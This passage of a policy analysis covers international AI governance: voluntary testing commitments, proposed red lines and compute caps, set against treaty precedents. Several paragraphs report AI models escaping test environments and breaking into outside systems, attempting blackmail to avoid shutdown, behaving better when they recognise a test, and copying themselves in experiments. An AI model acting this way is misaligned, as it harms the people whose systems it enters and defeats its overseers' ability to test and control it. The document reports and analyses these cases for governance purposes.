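Cost explains much of this support. The leading companies already run most of the tests that governments ask for, so a testing rule adds little to their costs and may burden smaller rivals more. Testing becomes expensive only when a bad result delays a launch while competitors go ahead, and the recent texts let the company decide whether to delay. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have more to lose because they cannot recall a model after release and users can remove its safeguards, a practice known as abliteration. The developers who signed the Paris Call acknowledged this risk and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open release, but they did not say what to do when these goals conflict.

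Testing also has willing sponsors, and objectors have no forum in which to veto it. Finland and Norway listed mandatory testing first in their September call. The institutes employ many of the people who design the tests, which makes them somewhat like the expert networks that Haas credited with shaping the ozone rules. But governments fund the institutes, and their name changes show how quickly a government can redirect its experts.

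The proposal also fits the accepted norm of licensing medicines and aircraft. Aviation is a useful model because, under the Chicago Convention of 1944, states recognise one another's airworthiness certificates if the certificates meet agreed minimum standards. Manufacturers want the certificates because their customers could not otherwise fly abroad. AI has no equivalent yet, but mutual recognition of tests would give companies a commercial reason to accept testing, just as trade restrictions gave states a reason to join the Montreal Protocol.

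In one respect, the comparison with drug trials makes AI testing look better than it is. A drug trial tests a product for a stated use, and a regulator decides whether to approve it. General-purpose models have no single use, and a test can show that a model can do something dangerous but can hardly prove that it can't.

The case for evaluations is weakest on visible harm, because a skipped test can't be photographed the way a child injured by a landmine can. In the United States, drug safety testing became mandatory only after a disaster made the harm visible. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred Americans. Congress had been considering a reform bill since 1933, and in 1938 it required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it.

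The incidents of 2026 have strengthened the link somewhat. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. Because these failures happened during testing, they are a weak argument for more testing, but they do support stricter rules about how companies test. Basu also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI had the warnings but nothing made it act on them, and the Accord and the Paris Call also leave open what must happen after a bad result.

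A testing norm can do some good without the support of every critical state. The EU can require tests for any model sold there, even if the US government disagrees. But a European rule on sales gives regulators little control over a model that a Californian company uses only internally, or one whose weights a Chinese company has already put online. Chinese developers signed at Seoul, but none was on the Paris Call's first lists.

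### Can testers keep up?

A norm requiring evaluations is only partly clear. Regulators can easily establish whether a company ran a test, but judging whether the test was any good is much harder, and is getting harder.

METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do, has published some of the best evidence that capabilities are getting harder to measure. It tracks models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes in half its attempts. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and has risen steeply since.

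Suppose the best models could complete 27-hour tasks, and the length of task they could complete doubled every 3.6 months. After a year, they would manage tasks of about 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks. Testers would need tasks that long, with answers that someone can check, and would have to pay skilled people to attempt them for comparison. International standards bodies often take about three years to agree on a standard, so a test that drafters chose at the start would probably be too easy for the models available when the standard was agreed.

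METR's tasks are largely software tasks, so its finding does not show that tests for help with biological weapons are failing in the same way. The trend may also slow. But models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave better than they would elsewhere, which is a problem for tests of every danger. Vermeer (2024) studied nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* and found that effective rules mostly rely on controlling physical things. An AI model is a file, so it is harder to inspect than explosive bullets, which could be weighed, or CFCs, which could be counted in tonnes.

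Drafters can write the duty to test models into the rule and leave the tests to experts who revise them, much as expert panels informed the ozone treaty's limits. This makes the norm more durable, but it also gives whoever chooses the experts control over most of what the norm requires.

### Do soft commitments harden?

The main objection is that testing spreads because it constrains so little. Companies and governments can endorse it without giving anything up, and it may protect them from stricter rules. The signatures partly support this. Meta rejected the EU code and did not sign the Paris Call, but it signed the Accord, which has no fines or thresholds. The Trump administration, which rejects global governance of AI, accepts auditors that companies choose themselves.

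Google fits the objection less well. It did not sign the Paris Call but did sign the far more demanding EU code, probably because the code was backed by law and offered the simplest way to comply. Companies accept real testing duties when the alternative is worse, so a list of willing signatories is a poor guide to what they would accept under pressure.

Supporters of soft commitments reply that these become binding over time. Political scientists disagree. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in 2000 that non-binding rules let states compromise and learn while they are uncertain, and that some later become law. Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack answered in 2010 that when states' interests conflict, governments also use soft rules to undermine binding ones. On the second view, the Accord is a way to hold off regulation by Congress and the EU.

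Trade in hazardous chemicals is a good precedent for voluntary rules becoming binding. In 1989 UN agencies introduced a voluntary procedure under which exporters of certain banned or restricted chemicals would first obtain the importing country's consent, and in 1998 governments turned it into a treaty, the Rotterdam Convention. But governments also adopted non-binding principles on forests at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, and there is still no global forest treaty.

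US rules on AI safety have both tightened and loosened since 2023. In October 2023, three months after companies made their first voluntary promises at the White House, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and in 2026 the companies were again making voluntary promises at the White House. California's law of September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which is close to the Seoul commitment with penalties added. But each company still writes its own framework, so a binding commitment can still demand little. The governor had vetoed a more demanding bill the year before.

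The history of nuclear safety agreements suggests which parts of a testing norm might become binding first. In January 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines for reporting accidents whose effects cross borders. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, Soviet officials kept quiet for two days, and by September governments had adopted a binding convention that drew heavily on the guidelines. They could move quickly because reporting was a light obligation and the text was ready. A binding convention on the safety of the reactors themselves took until 1994, and it has no penalties. If AI follows the same course, a serious accident could soon make the Paris Call's promises on incident reporting compulsory, while a threshold that stops a release would take much longer to agree on.

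## Red lines: prohibiting particular AI uses and behaviours

Under the White House Accord and the Paris Call, a company that gets a bad test result largely decides for itself what to do next. A red line removes that choice by prohibiting the use or behaviour. Red lines therefore restrict companies more than tests do, and governments have adopted far fewer of them.

### Uses, behaviours and development

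People use "red line" for prohibitions on different things. A red line on use restricts people, for example by forbidding governments to let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. A red line on behaviour restricts what a system does even when nobody told it to, such as copying itself to other computers. A red line on development would stop companies from building some kind of system at all. The usual example is superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task.

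*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, uses public surveillance to explain the difference between red lines on use and on behaviour. A red line on use prohibits anyone from deploying a system to track people in the street, even if the system is capable of it. A red line on behaviour requires the developer to build a system that refuses to do this even when a user insists. This moves the duty from the user to the developer, who must show in advance that the system will comply.

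| Red line on | Example | Harm | Clarity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Launching nuclear weapons without a human decision | Easy to picture, with a government to blame | Easy to define, but hidden inside military systems | Low if nobody wants the use, high if armies or police do |
| Behaviour | A system copying itself without permission | Few or no victims yet, though computer viruses are familiar | Varies: copying is easier to define than seeking power | Moderate, mostly the cost of proving compliance |
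| Development | Building superintelligence | Extreme, but only forecast | No agreed test | Very high for the leading companies |

What governments would give up by accepting a red line varies most among bans on particular uses. Generals do not want a computer to start a nuclear war, but many police forces want facial recognition, and armies want weapons that work without a radio link. In early 2026 the US Department of War, which had a $200 million contract with Anthropic, wanted the company to drop its bans on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but Anthropic refused.

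The harm from superintelligence would be worse than any other on the list, but several leading companies are openly trying to build it. A regulator also couldn't measure whether a system surpasses people at nearly everything until somebody had built one, which is too late for a ban on building it.

### From Beijing to the Human Rights Council

In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They proposed five red lines, printed in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). An AI system should never be able to:

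- make copies of itself, or improve itself, unless people explicitly approve and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things

The last red line protects the other four, since none of them can be enforced on a model that can fool its testers. The scientists wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross the lines, and governments to register large models. They also wanted access to global markets to depend on whether a country's rules pass an international audit. This market-access proposal resembles the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, and it is the only part of the statement that would put pressure on a country that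 refused to join.

*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, published on the website of the research group FAR.AI, reports that the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm. This did not commit the officials to anything, but it mattered that Chinese scientists had signed the proposal. The same dialogue later issued a declaration in London that concentrated on cyberattacks and biological weapons, a shift towards harms that people could already see. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, the scientists treated events in cybersecurity as a warning about loss of control.

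The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* took the idea to governments in September 2025, at the start of the General Assembly's high-level week. CeSIA, the French group that later criticised the Paris Call, organised it with The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines and have them working, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including former heads of state, fifteen winners of Nobel or Turing prizes, OpenAI's chief scientist and several leading Chinese researchers.

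To get so many signatories, the organisers avoided some difficult issues. They left out the word "extinction" because they expected it to put off heads of state. They gave examples of red lines, six on uses and four on behaviours, without endorsing any in particular, and left the definitions to scientists and diplomats. The campaign had a deadline but, unlike the landmine campaign, it had no text for an agreement and no government took on the role Canada had played.

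The organisers say the same six subjects came up independently at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. But one campaign convened the workshops, so they were not fully independent. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists seven areas from one such meeting and warns that its specific red lines do not represent full consensus. Experts who agree that cyberattacks are a problem may still disagree about what a model must never be able to do.

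In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much blunter statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio signed, as did political opponents such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, who held senior posts under Obama and Biden. The statement is clear as a moral demand, but it set no date, named no forum and gave no way to tell whether a company had broken the ban.

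On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, who heads the UN's human rights office, warned the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. He asked a narrower audience, the countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains, to agree on what AI should never be permitted to do. These countries are roughly the critical states. He also asked for independent verification, and Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reports that he planned to write to the companies directly.

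Türk had an advantage over earlier campaigners because he could point to actual events. He said that an AI that "escapes its testing environment" or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off is too powerful. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) connects the remark to a July incident in which one of OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Fifteen American state attorneys general demanded that evidence be kept. Researchers at more than one laboratory have also seen models attempt blackmail in tests. No one has yet been injured in these cases, and injuries were what made landmines an urgent subject. But the cases are real, whereas most governments saw blinding lasers as science fiction in 1986.

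### What governments have agreed as the deadline arrives

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not agreed on a general set of red lines or a way to enforce them. The campaign's more modest goal for the end of the year was either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers to start them, and neither has appeared. The organisers had also hoped that leaders would endorse a first list at the New Delhi summit and that the UN's Global Dialogue would define the lines in July, but neither meeting did so. Guterres has asked for a framework within a year, which moves the next deadline to late 2027.

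The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have made some progress together. In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by the American account, agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions that use AI.

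Reports of Trump and Xi's agreement on military AI leave its scope unclear. In a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, describes the agreement in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions", AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no major operation should be launched without human involvement. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the other two probably would not. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

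Løvold reported that American diplomats in Geneva spent the same week resisting negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons. The two positions are consistent, because a spoken understanding between two leaders lets each army decide what involvement means, while a protocol would give that decision to drafters from many countries. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) adds that Trump used the Shenzhen talks to warn that regulation could hamper innovation. He and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

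### Two red lines that governments did adopt

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment two years earlier, and American officials had been pressing China and Russia to match it.

This red line was easy to accept for several reasons. Everyone can picture the harm. Neither leader gave anything up, because no president wants to hand his most important power to a computer. The two leaders could agree without a forum in which others might object, and both countries were critical states in their own right. They also didn't raise the hardest question, verification.

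The American and Chinese leaders' statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Global Call's organisers describe a broader prohibition on delegating launch authority "or critical command-and-control decisions" to AI, and say that the United States and China have already agreed to the principle. Under the leaders' statement, an AI system may still analyse radar data, judge that an attack is under way and recommend a response to a president who has ten minutes to decide. Russia has not joined the statement. There is also no evidence that it changed anyone's conduct, since both governments appear to have had the same policy already.

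The European Union went further on different subjects, listing eight prohibited practices in its AI Act of 2024. The bans took effect in February 2025. Companies and public bodies may not use AI for social scoring, which means judging people by their behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. They also may not use AI to manipulate people through subliminal techniques that cause significant harm, to exploit the weaknesses of children or disabled people, or to build facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

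The EU could do this because it already had a legislature, courts and a body of law on privacy and fundamental rights. No single government could veto the Act, and companies that wanted European customers had to accept it. The strictness of each ban depended on how much governments and companies stood to lose. Hardly any European firm sold social scoring, so that ban met little resistance. Police forces, however, wanted to use live facial recognition in public places. The European Parliament voted to ban this completely in 2023, but national governments obtained exceptions for finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes. The rule on live facial recognition is therefore not a red line, if that means a ban that holds whatever the benefits. The Act also leaves out military and national security uses, where governments would have had most to lose.

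Other agreements rank lower on the scale from endorsement to binding law. In 2021, all of UNESCO's members, including China, accepted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, but China has not dismantled its camera networks. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is a binding treaty, but it requires its parties only to assess whether they need prohibitions.

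### A worked example: AI systems that copy themselves

A ban on unauthorised copying appears in nearly every list of red lines. The World Economic Forum (2025) used it as an example of a behavioural red line, and the OECD.AI article describes it as one that drafters can define. Copying is an identifiable event, whereas power-seeking is hard to identify because a system that gathers information or computing time for a harmless task also increases what it can do.

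Published versions of the proposed ban on AI self-replication differ. The Beijing scientists said no system should be *able* to copy or improve itself without approval, and they counted creating new systems of similar ability as copying. The Global Call's example would prohibit developing systems with this ability, while the World Economic Forum's example concerns systems that actually use it.

The difference determines whether anyone has already broken the rule. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two freely downloadable models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, the tools to run commands on a computer that held the models' own files. When told to replicate, Meta's model produced a separate working copy in half of the trials and Alibaba's in 90 per cent. On a strict reading of the Beijing wording, these models crossed the red line two years ago. But they would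 not have broken a ban on unauthorised acts, because the researchers told them to replicate and supplied the files.

Drafters would also have to define a copy, because cloud software routinely starts extra instances of a model when demand rises, and an AI agent may launch several more to divide up its work. They would have to specify whose permission counts too, since a criminal who orders a model to spread across other people's computers has, in a sense, authorised it. The obvious solution is to require the computer owner's permission, which would tie the ban to an accepted norm, since most countries already punish breaking into computers. In 1988 an American student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled thousands of machines, and a court convicted him under an ordinary computer crime law.

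This definition is clear and familiar, but it misses a case that worries many safety researchers: a model making a hidden copy of itself inside its own developer's data centre. Covering that case means regulating activity on a company's own machines, which is harder for governments to monitor and more intrusive for companies.

Violations would also be hard to prove. If investigators find a stolen model running on a rented server, the files do not show whether the model or a person put them there. The developer's logs might, but the developer holds them and has reason to fear what they contain. The problem is worse with a downloadable model, because thousands of lawful copies exist and an unlawful one looks the same.

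The Beijing scientists tried to avoid this problem by requiring proof before release, but such proof is hard to obtain. Suppose a tester gives a model 3,000 opportunities to copy itself without permission and it takes none of them. The tester can then be 95 per cent confident that it would do so less than about once in 1,000 opportunities. If people then run the model in ten million similar sessions, up to about 10,000 unauthorised copies would still be consistent with the test result. Reducing that figure to one would take around thirty million clean trials. Even those would prove little if the model recognised the tests, or if users searched for instructions that the testers had not tried. On whether developers of current language models can prove that their systems will stay within a red line, the OECD.AI article says "probably they cannot".

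Its remedy is to keep the requirement and let developers find a way to meet it, as regulators do with nuclear plants. The principle is reasonable, but it changes what governments would be agreeing to. If no developer could prove that it obeyed a ban on copying, the ban would in practice prohibit releasing advanced models. Scores on the eight predictors therefore depend heavily on which rule the drafters choose.

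| Predictor | Ban on the act of copying | Duty to prove beforehand that a model won't copy itself |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Weak to moderate: real escapes, few or no victims | The same |
| Fit | Strong: computer crime law | Moderate: licensing of nuclear plants and medicines |
| Clarity | Moderate to define, weak to detect | Weak: no accepted method of proof |
| Cost | Low: developers don't want to lose control of their models | Very high: could halt releases |
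| Sponsor | Scientists and campaigners, no leading state | The same |
| Venue | A US-Chinese statement or a UN resolution would do | Needs a treaty with inspectors |
| Critical states | Few states, with some interest of their own in complying | The same few states, each afraid of stopping alone |
| Timing | Good after the incidents of 2026 | Poor: companies are releasing models quickly |

The holdouts' incentives explain most of the gap between the columns. An escaped model harms people wherever it spreads, so a country that stays out can damage those that join, as with CFCs. Unlike CFC producers, AI companies gain something from compliance even if their rivals cheat, because their models are their most valuable property and they don't want uncontrolled copies. The American and Chinese governments could forbid models from copying themselves without authorisation and lose almost nothing. Their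 intelligence agencies could still write self-spreading malware, because humans would have authorised it.

Once the rule requires proof, each government has to worry that its companies will delay releases while the other side's companies go ahead. Developers of downloadable models, several of them Chinese, would face the greatest burden because they cannot supervise copies on other people's machines. The most likely result is therefore a short statement against uncontrolled self-copying, perhaps with a promise to report incidents through the channel Trump and Xi have set up. That would be a real norm, and useful if a model escaped, but it would do little to prevent an escape.

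### Precision first or later

Sceptics say that red lines are too vague to verify, and that a vague prohibition is worse than none because governments can claim to respect it while changing nothing. The UNESCO recommendation and the long argument in Geneva over what counts as an autonomous weapon both support this view. The OECD.AI article, which supports the campaign, agrees that nobody can test or enforce a red line without precise definitions. It suggests starting with cases that are plainly acceptable or plainly unacceptable, then narrowing the grey area between them.

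Supporters of starting with a loosely defined prohibition reply that people have to decide something is intolerable before experts will bother to define it. The landmine campaign asked for a total ban years before diplomats settled the wording, and the simplicity of that demand drew in the public. Precise limits can also encourage companies to stop just short of them. This argument has some merit as an account of how subjects reach the agenda, and it explains why the superintelligence statement attracted such an odd mixture of signatories.

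The Global Call's organisers cite the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, as proof that rivals can agree on prohibitions. Rivals did agree, and hardly any government now defends such weapons in public, but the convention is less convincing evidence that they will comply. It defined the banned weapons by their purpose and provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. The organisers call for verification partly for this reason. The later Chemical Weapons Convention also defines weapons by purpose but adds lists of chemicals and an inspectorate, so a broad moral rule can be checked if governments pay for checking and let inspectors in. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that independent auditors could verify limits on advanced AI development too. It is unclear whether Washington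 and Beijing would admit them.

The UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning, another precedent on the organisers' list, is more awkward for them. France and Germany had proposed a treaty against cloning babies in 2001, and no government defended the practice. But the United States and others insisted that the treaty also ban cloning embryos for research, which Britain and several other countries allowed. The dispute over scope ended the treaty talks, and the General Assembly instead passed a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Drafters of a ban on self-copying would risk a similar dispute if they kept the Beijing wording. Hardly anyone wants AI systems to escape, but that wording also covers systems that improve themselves or build better ones, and AI companies want to automate much of that work.

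## Compute caps: limiting the computation used to train models

A ban on self-copying depends on what counts as a copy, and the 2025 call to ban superintelligence gave no test for superintelligence. A compute cap avoids such arguments over definitions because it limits only the computation used to train a model. Developers could build any model whose training stayed within a fixed limit, whatever the model could do.

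### Thresholds and caps

To train a model, developers run huge quantities of text through it and adjust billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. The training computation is the total number of additions and multiplications this takes. If each chip sustains 10^15 operations a second, a developer with 13,000 chips would need about 90 days to perform 10^26 operations.

A compute cap prohibits anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of computation. A compute threshold lets developers exceed the set amount, but those who do take on duties such as testing or reporting. Legislators have adopted several thresholds, but no government has adopted a cap.

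| Law | Threshold | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 (revoked in January 2025) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developers report training plans and safety tests to the government |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Regulators presume a "systemic risk", which brings in the Act's testing and reporting duties |
| California law, September 2025 | 10^26, with heavier duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | Developers report serious incidents, and the larger ones publish a safety framework |
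| New York law, December 2025 | 10^26, with a similar revenue test | Much the same as in California |

The European figure is only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is less dangerous than the figure implies, and the European Commission can apply the same rules to smaller models or change the figure. California's law also counts computation that developers use to modify a model after its first training run.

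Compute thresholds have spread because they forbid nothing. One of the companies they regulate has asked for a stricter one. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had called California's threshold of 10^26 FLOPs a starting point, has recommended 10^25 since June. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models just under the current threshold.

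Legal thresholds make a cap somewhat easier to introduce, since companies already have to count operations to find out whether the law applies to them. But a company that welcomes a duty to report above 10^25 operations has not agreed to a cap at that level.

### Two draft treaties

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (November 2023) was the first detailed draft of a cap. It proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, including a ban on training above an agreed amount of computation. It took some of its principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The nuclear precedent fits awkwardly because that treaty let five states keep their weapons while the others gave up the option of acquiring them, whereas a compute cap would put nearly all of its burden on the leaders in AI.

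Two years later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The agreement would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations, or use more than 10^23 to modify an existing one. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would stay legal if developers declared them and accepted monitoring. People could keep using today's AI applications.

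Much of the draft concerns verification, because the two governments would not trust each other. Owners of any cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025, would have to put it in a declared facility where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory.

The limit on cluster size helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 x 10^16 operations a second, so they would need two years to reach 10^24 operations. A small owner could hardly break the cap alone, even if inspectors never visited. A hundred such owners working together would need only about a week at full speed, though training across separate sites is slower and harder to hide.

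The draft also prohibits some research, including work that advances towards superintelligence and work that would make the agreement harder to verify. Enforcing this would be much more intrusive than counting chips, since inspectors would have to find out what scientists are working on. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

Another proposal caps the share of a company's computation that goes into making models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that uses 64 per cent of its computation for such research. Companies would publish their figures, an independent auditor would check them, and a cap of 15 per cent would push the rest towards customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, roughly estimate that a cap starting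 in January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by a year. They don't think a year would be enough, and want governments to use it to negotiate something more durable.

A limit on the percentage of a company's computing power that can go to research is easier to win support for than a cap on training, because the company can still earn money from its chips. But a company that doubles its stock of chips also doubles the amount of computing power it can use for research.

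### Why a cap looks enforceable

Compute caps are clearer than most AI proposals. Vermeer's historical comparison found that effective rules mostly control physical things, and large training runs occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors can check how many chips a company has and how long they ran, even if they cannot tell whether a model is power-seeking.

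Few companies make the equipment. Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and TSMC depends on ASML's machines. A government could start tracking the chips by checking the sales records of a few companies. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, so its officials already have some experience tracking them.

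That experience is also an obstacle. The United States uses export controls to compete with China, and China would have to accept chip inspections designed partly by the government that denies it chips. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants Washington to cooperate with Beijing on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The two aims are compatible, but a Chinese official might reasonably ask what China would get in return for cooperating.

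A cap would also affect few developers. Perhaps a dozen companies can afford to train at 10^26 operations, nearly all of them American or Chinese. Most governments would give up nothing by signing, so signatures should come quickly, as they did for the leaders' call in September, but most would be worth little. The norm would depend on two critical states, the United States and China, though Taiwan and the Netherlands could play useful supporting roles.

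### What the United States and China would give up

The American and Chinese governments would have to limit a technology on which they are staking much of their economic and military future. An equal cap would put the United States at a greater disadvantage. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in AI computation over China at about nine to one. A cap on each training run would stop American companies from using that advantage to train larger models than their rivals can.

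Parrack nevertheless thinks the United States could slow down under a cap and still keep most of its strength. He argues that its research lead is only a few months and that its larger advantage is in chips, which can also run more AI workers across the economy and the armed forces. But that advantage would also weaken a cap on single runs, because a country with nine times the chips can carry out far more runs just below the limit and learn from all of them.

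Even if both governments wanted a cap, each might wait for the other to go first, as in the ozone example. Trade restrictions help less here, because neither government can easily punish the other without facing retaliation.

Campaigners for a compute cap have no visible victims to cite. The closest case is the Hugging Face incident, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, admits that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, but that is a forecast. Opponents can point to the more concrete harm of delayed cures. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within a decade, and writes that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Campaigners against landmines could show photographs of the people their treaty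 would protect, whereas the most recognisable people in a campaign for a compute cap might be patients waiting for a cure.

Another obstacle to caps is that no company is preparing to sell a substitute for large training runs, whereas DuPont expected to sell replacements for CFCs. Aguirre argues that companies can build controllable AI tools that cure diseases and help scientists. These might satisfy many customers, but they don't give governments the strategic advantage they hope to gain from the most powerful models.

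The nearest parallel to DuPont would be a company that gets more out of each computing operation than its rivals, because under a cap it could sell the best model anyone was allowed to train. Anthropic would fit if it is right about its own efficiency, but it has asked for lower thresholds, not a cap.

### How a fixed cap erodes

Compute caps are meant to address worries about what models can do, but developers keep finding ways to do more with less computation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many tests on one numerical scale to compare models that had never taken the same ones. They used this scale to estimate that training becomes about six times more efficient each year.

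At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations to train today will need a sixth as many next year, about 1.7 x 10^25, and 2.8 x 10^24 the year after. A cap meant to hold capability constant has to fall just as fast, halving every four or five months. If negotiators leave it at 10^26 for two years, developers will be able to train models that would have taken 3.6 x 10^27 operations when the cap began.

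The result depends heavily on the rate.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap after one year | Cap after two years | Time for the cap to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 x 10^25 | 1.1 x 10^25 | 7.6 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 x 10^25 | 2.8 x 10^24 | 4.6 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 x 10^24 | 2.8 x 10^22 | 2 months |

The last row comes from *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong about how quickly the computation needed to match an earlier model falls. A critic replied that the figure depends mainly on a few models, including Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had used a lot of computation to make up for poor methods. The critic expected that excluding these models would give a figure close to earlier estimates. But the speed of catching up is arguably what matters for a cap, because a regulator wants to know how little computation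 someone else would need to reproduce a dangerous ability.

The sixfold rate may overstate the problem at lower caps, because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers, in which one technique makes a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. If improvements do follow this pattern, developers held to small runs would lose part of the gain, and the cap would not have to fall quite as steeply.

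Progress has sped up since the sixfold estimate appeared, however. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic by METR, the group that measures time horizons. METR found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing some of the research. Not all of this progress comes from efficiency, but AI that improves training methods would weaken a cap faster.

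On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published evidence that a cap of 10^26 operations, the American threshold, would already be too loose. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models it released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less computation than that. Kaplan (2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms and says that public estimates of Anthropic's training computation have usually been too high.

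The disclosure worried some supporters of verified treaties. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that such plans depend on monitoring every cluster big enough to train a dangerous model, and that unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough, if they aren't already. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" models could still exclude the strongest ones, which may have used more than 10^26. In that case, the most dangerous abilities might still need clusters large enough for inspectors to find. That is a good reply, but only the companies know the numbers that would settle the question, and they usually keep them secret for competitive reasons.

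Drafters would also have to decide which computation counts. After pretraining, the first stage of training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models that predicted text almost equally well after pretraining. On an index of overall capability, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149. Reinforcement learning supplied most of the difference, so a cap on pretraining alone would have treated the three as nearly identical.

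Counting all training closes that gap, but a training cap still omits the computation a finished model uses to think about a question. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on frontier AI assume that larger pretraining runs are the route to more capable models, while companies were turning to models that reason at length when used.

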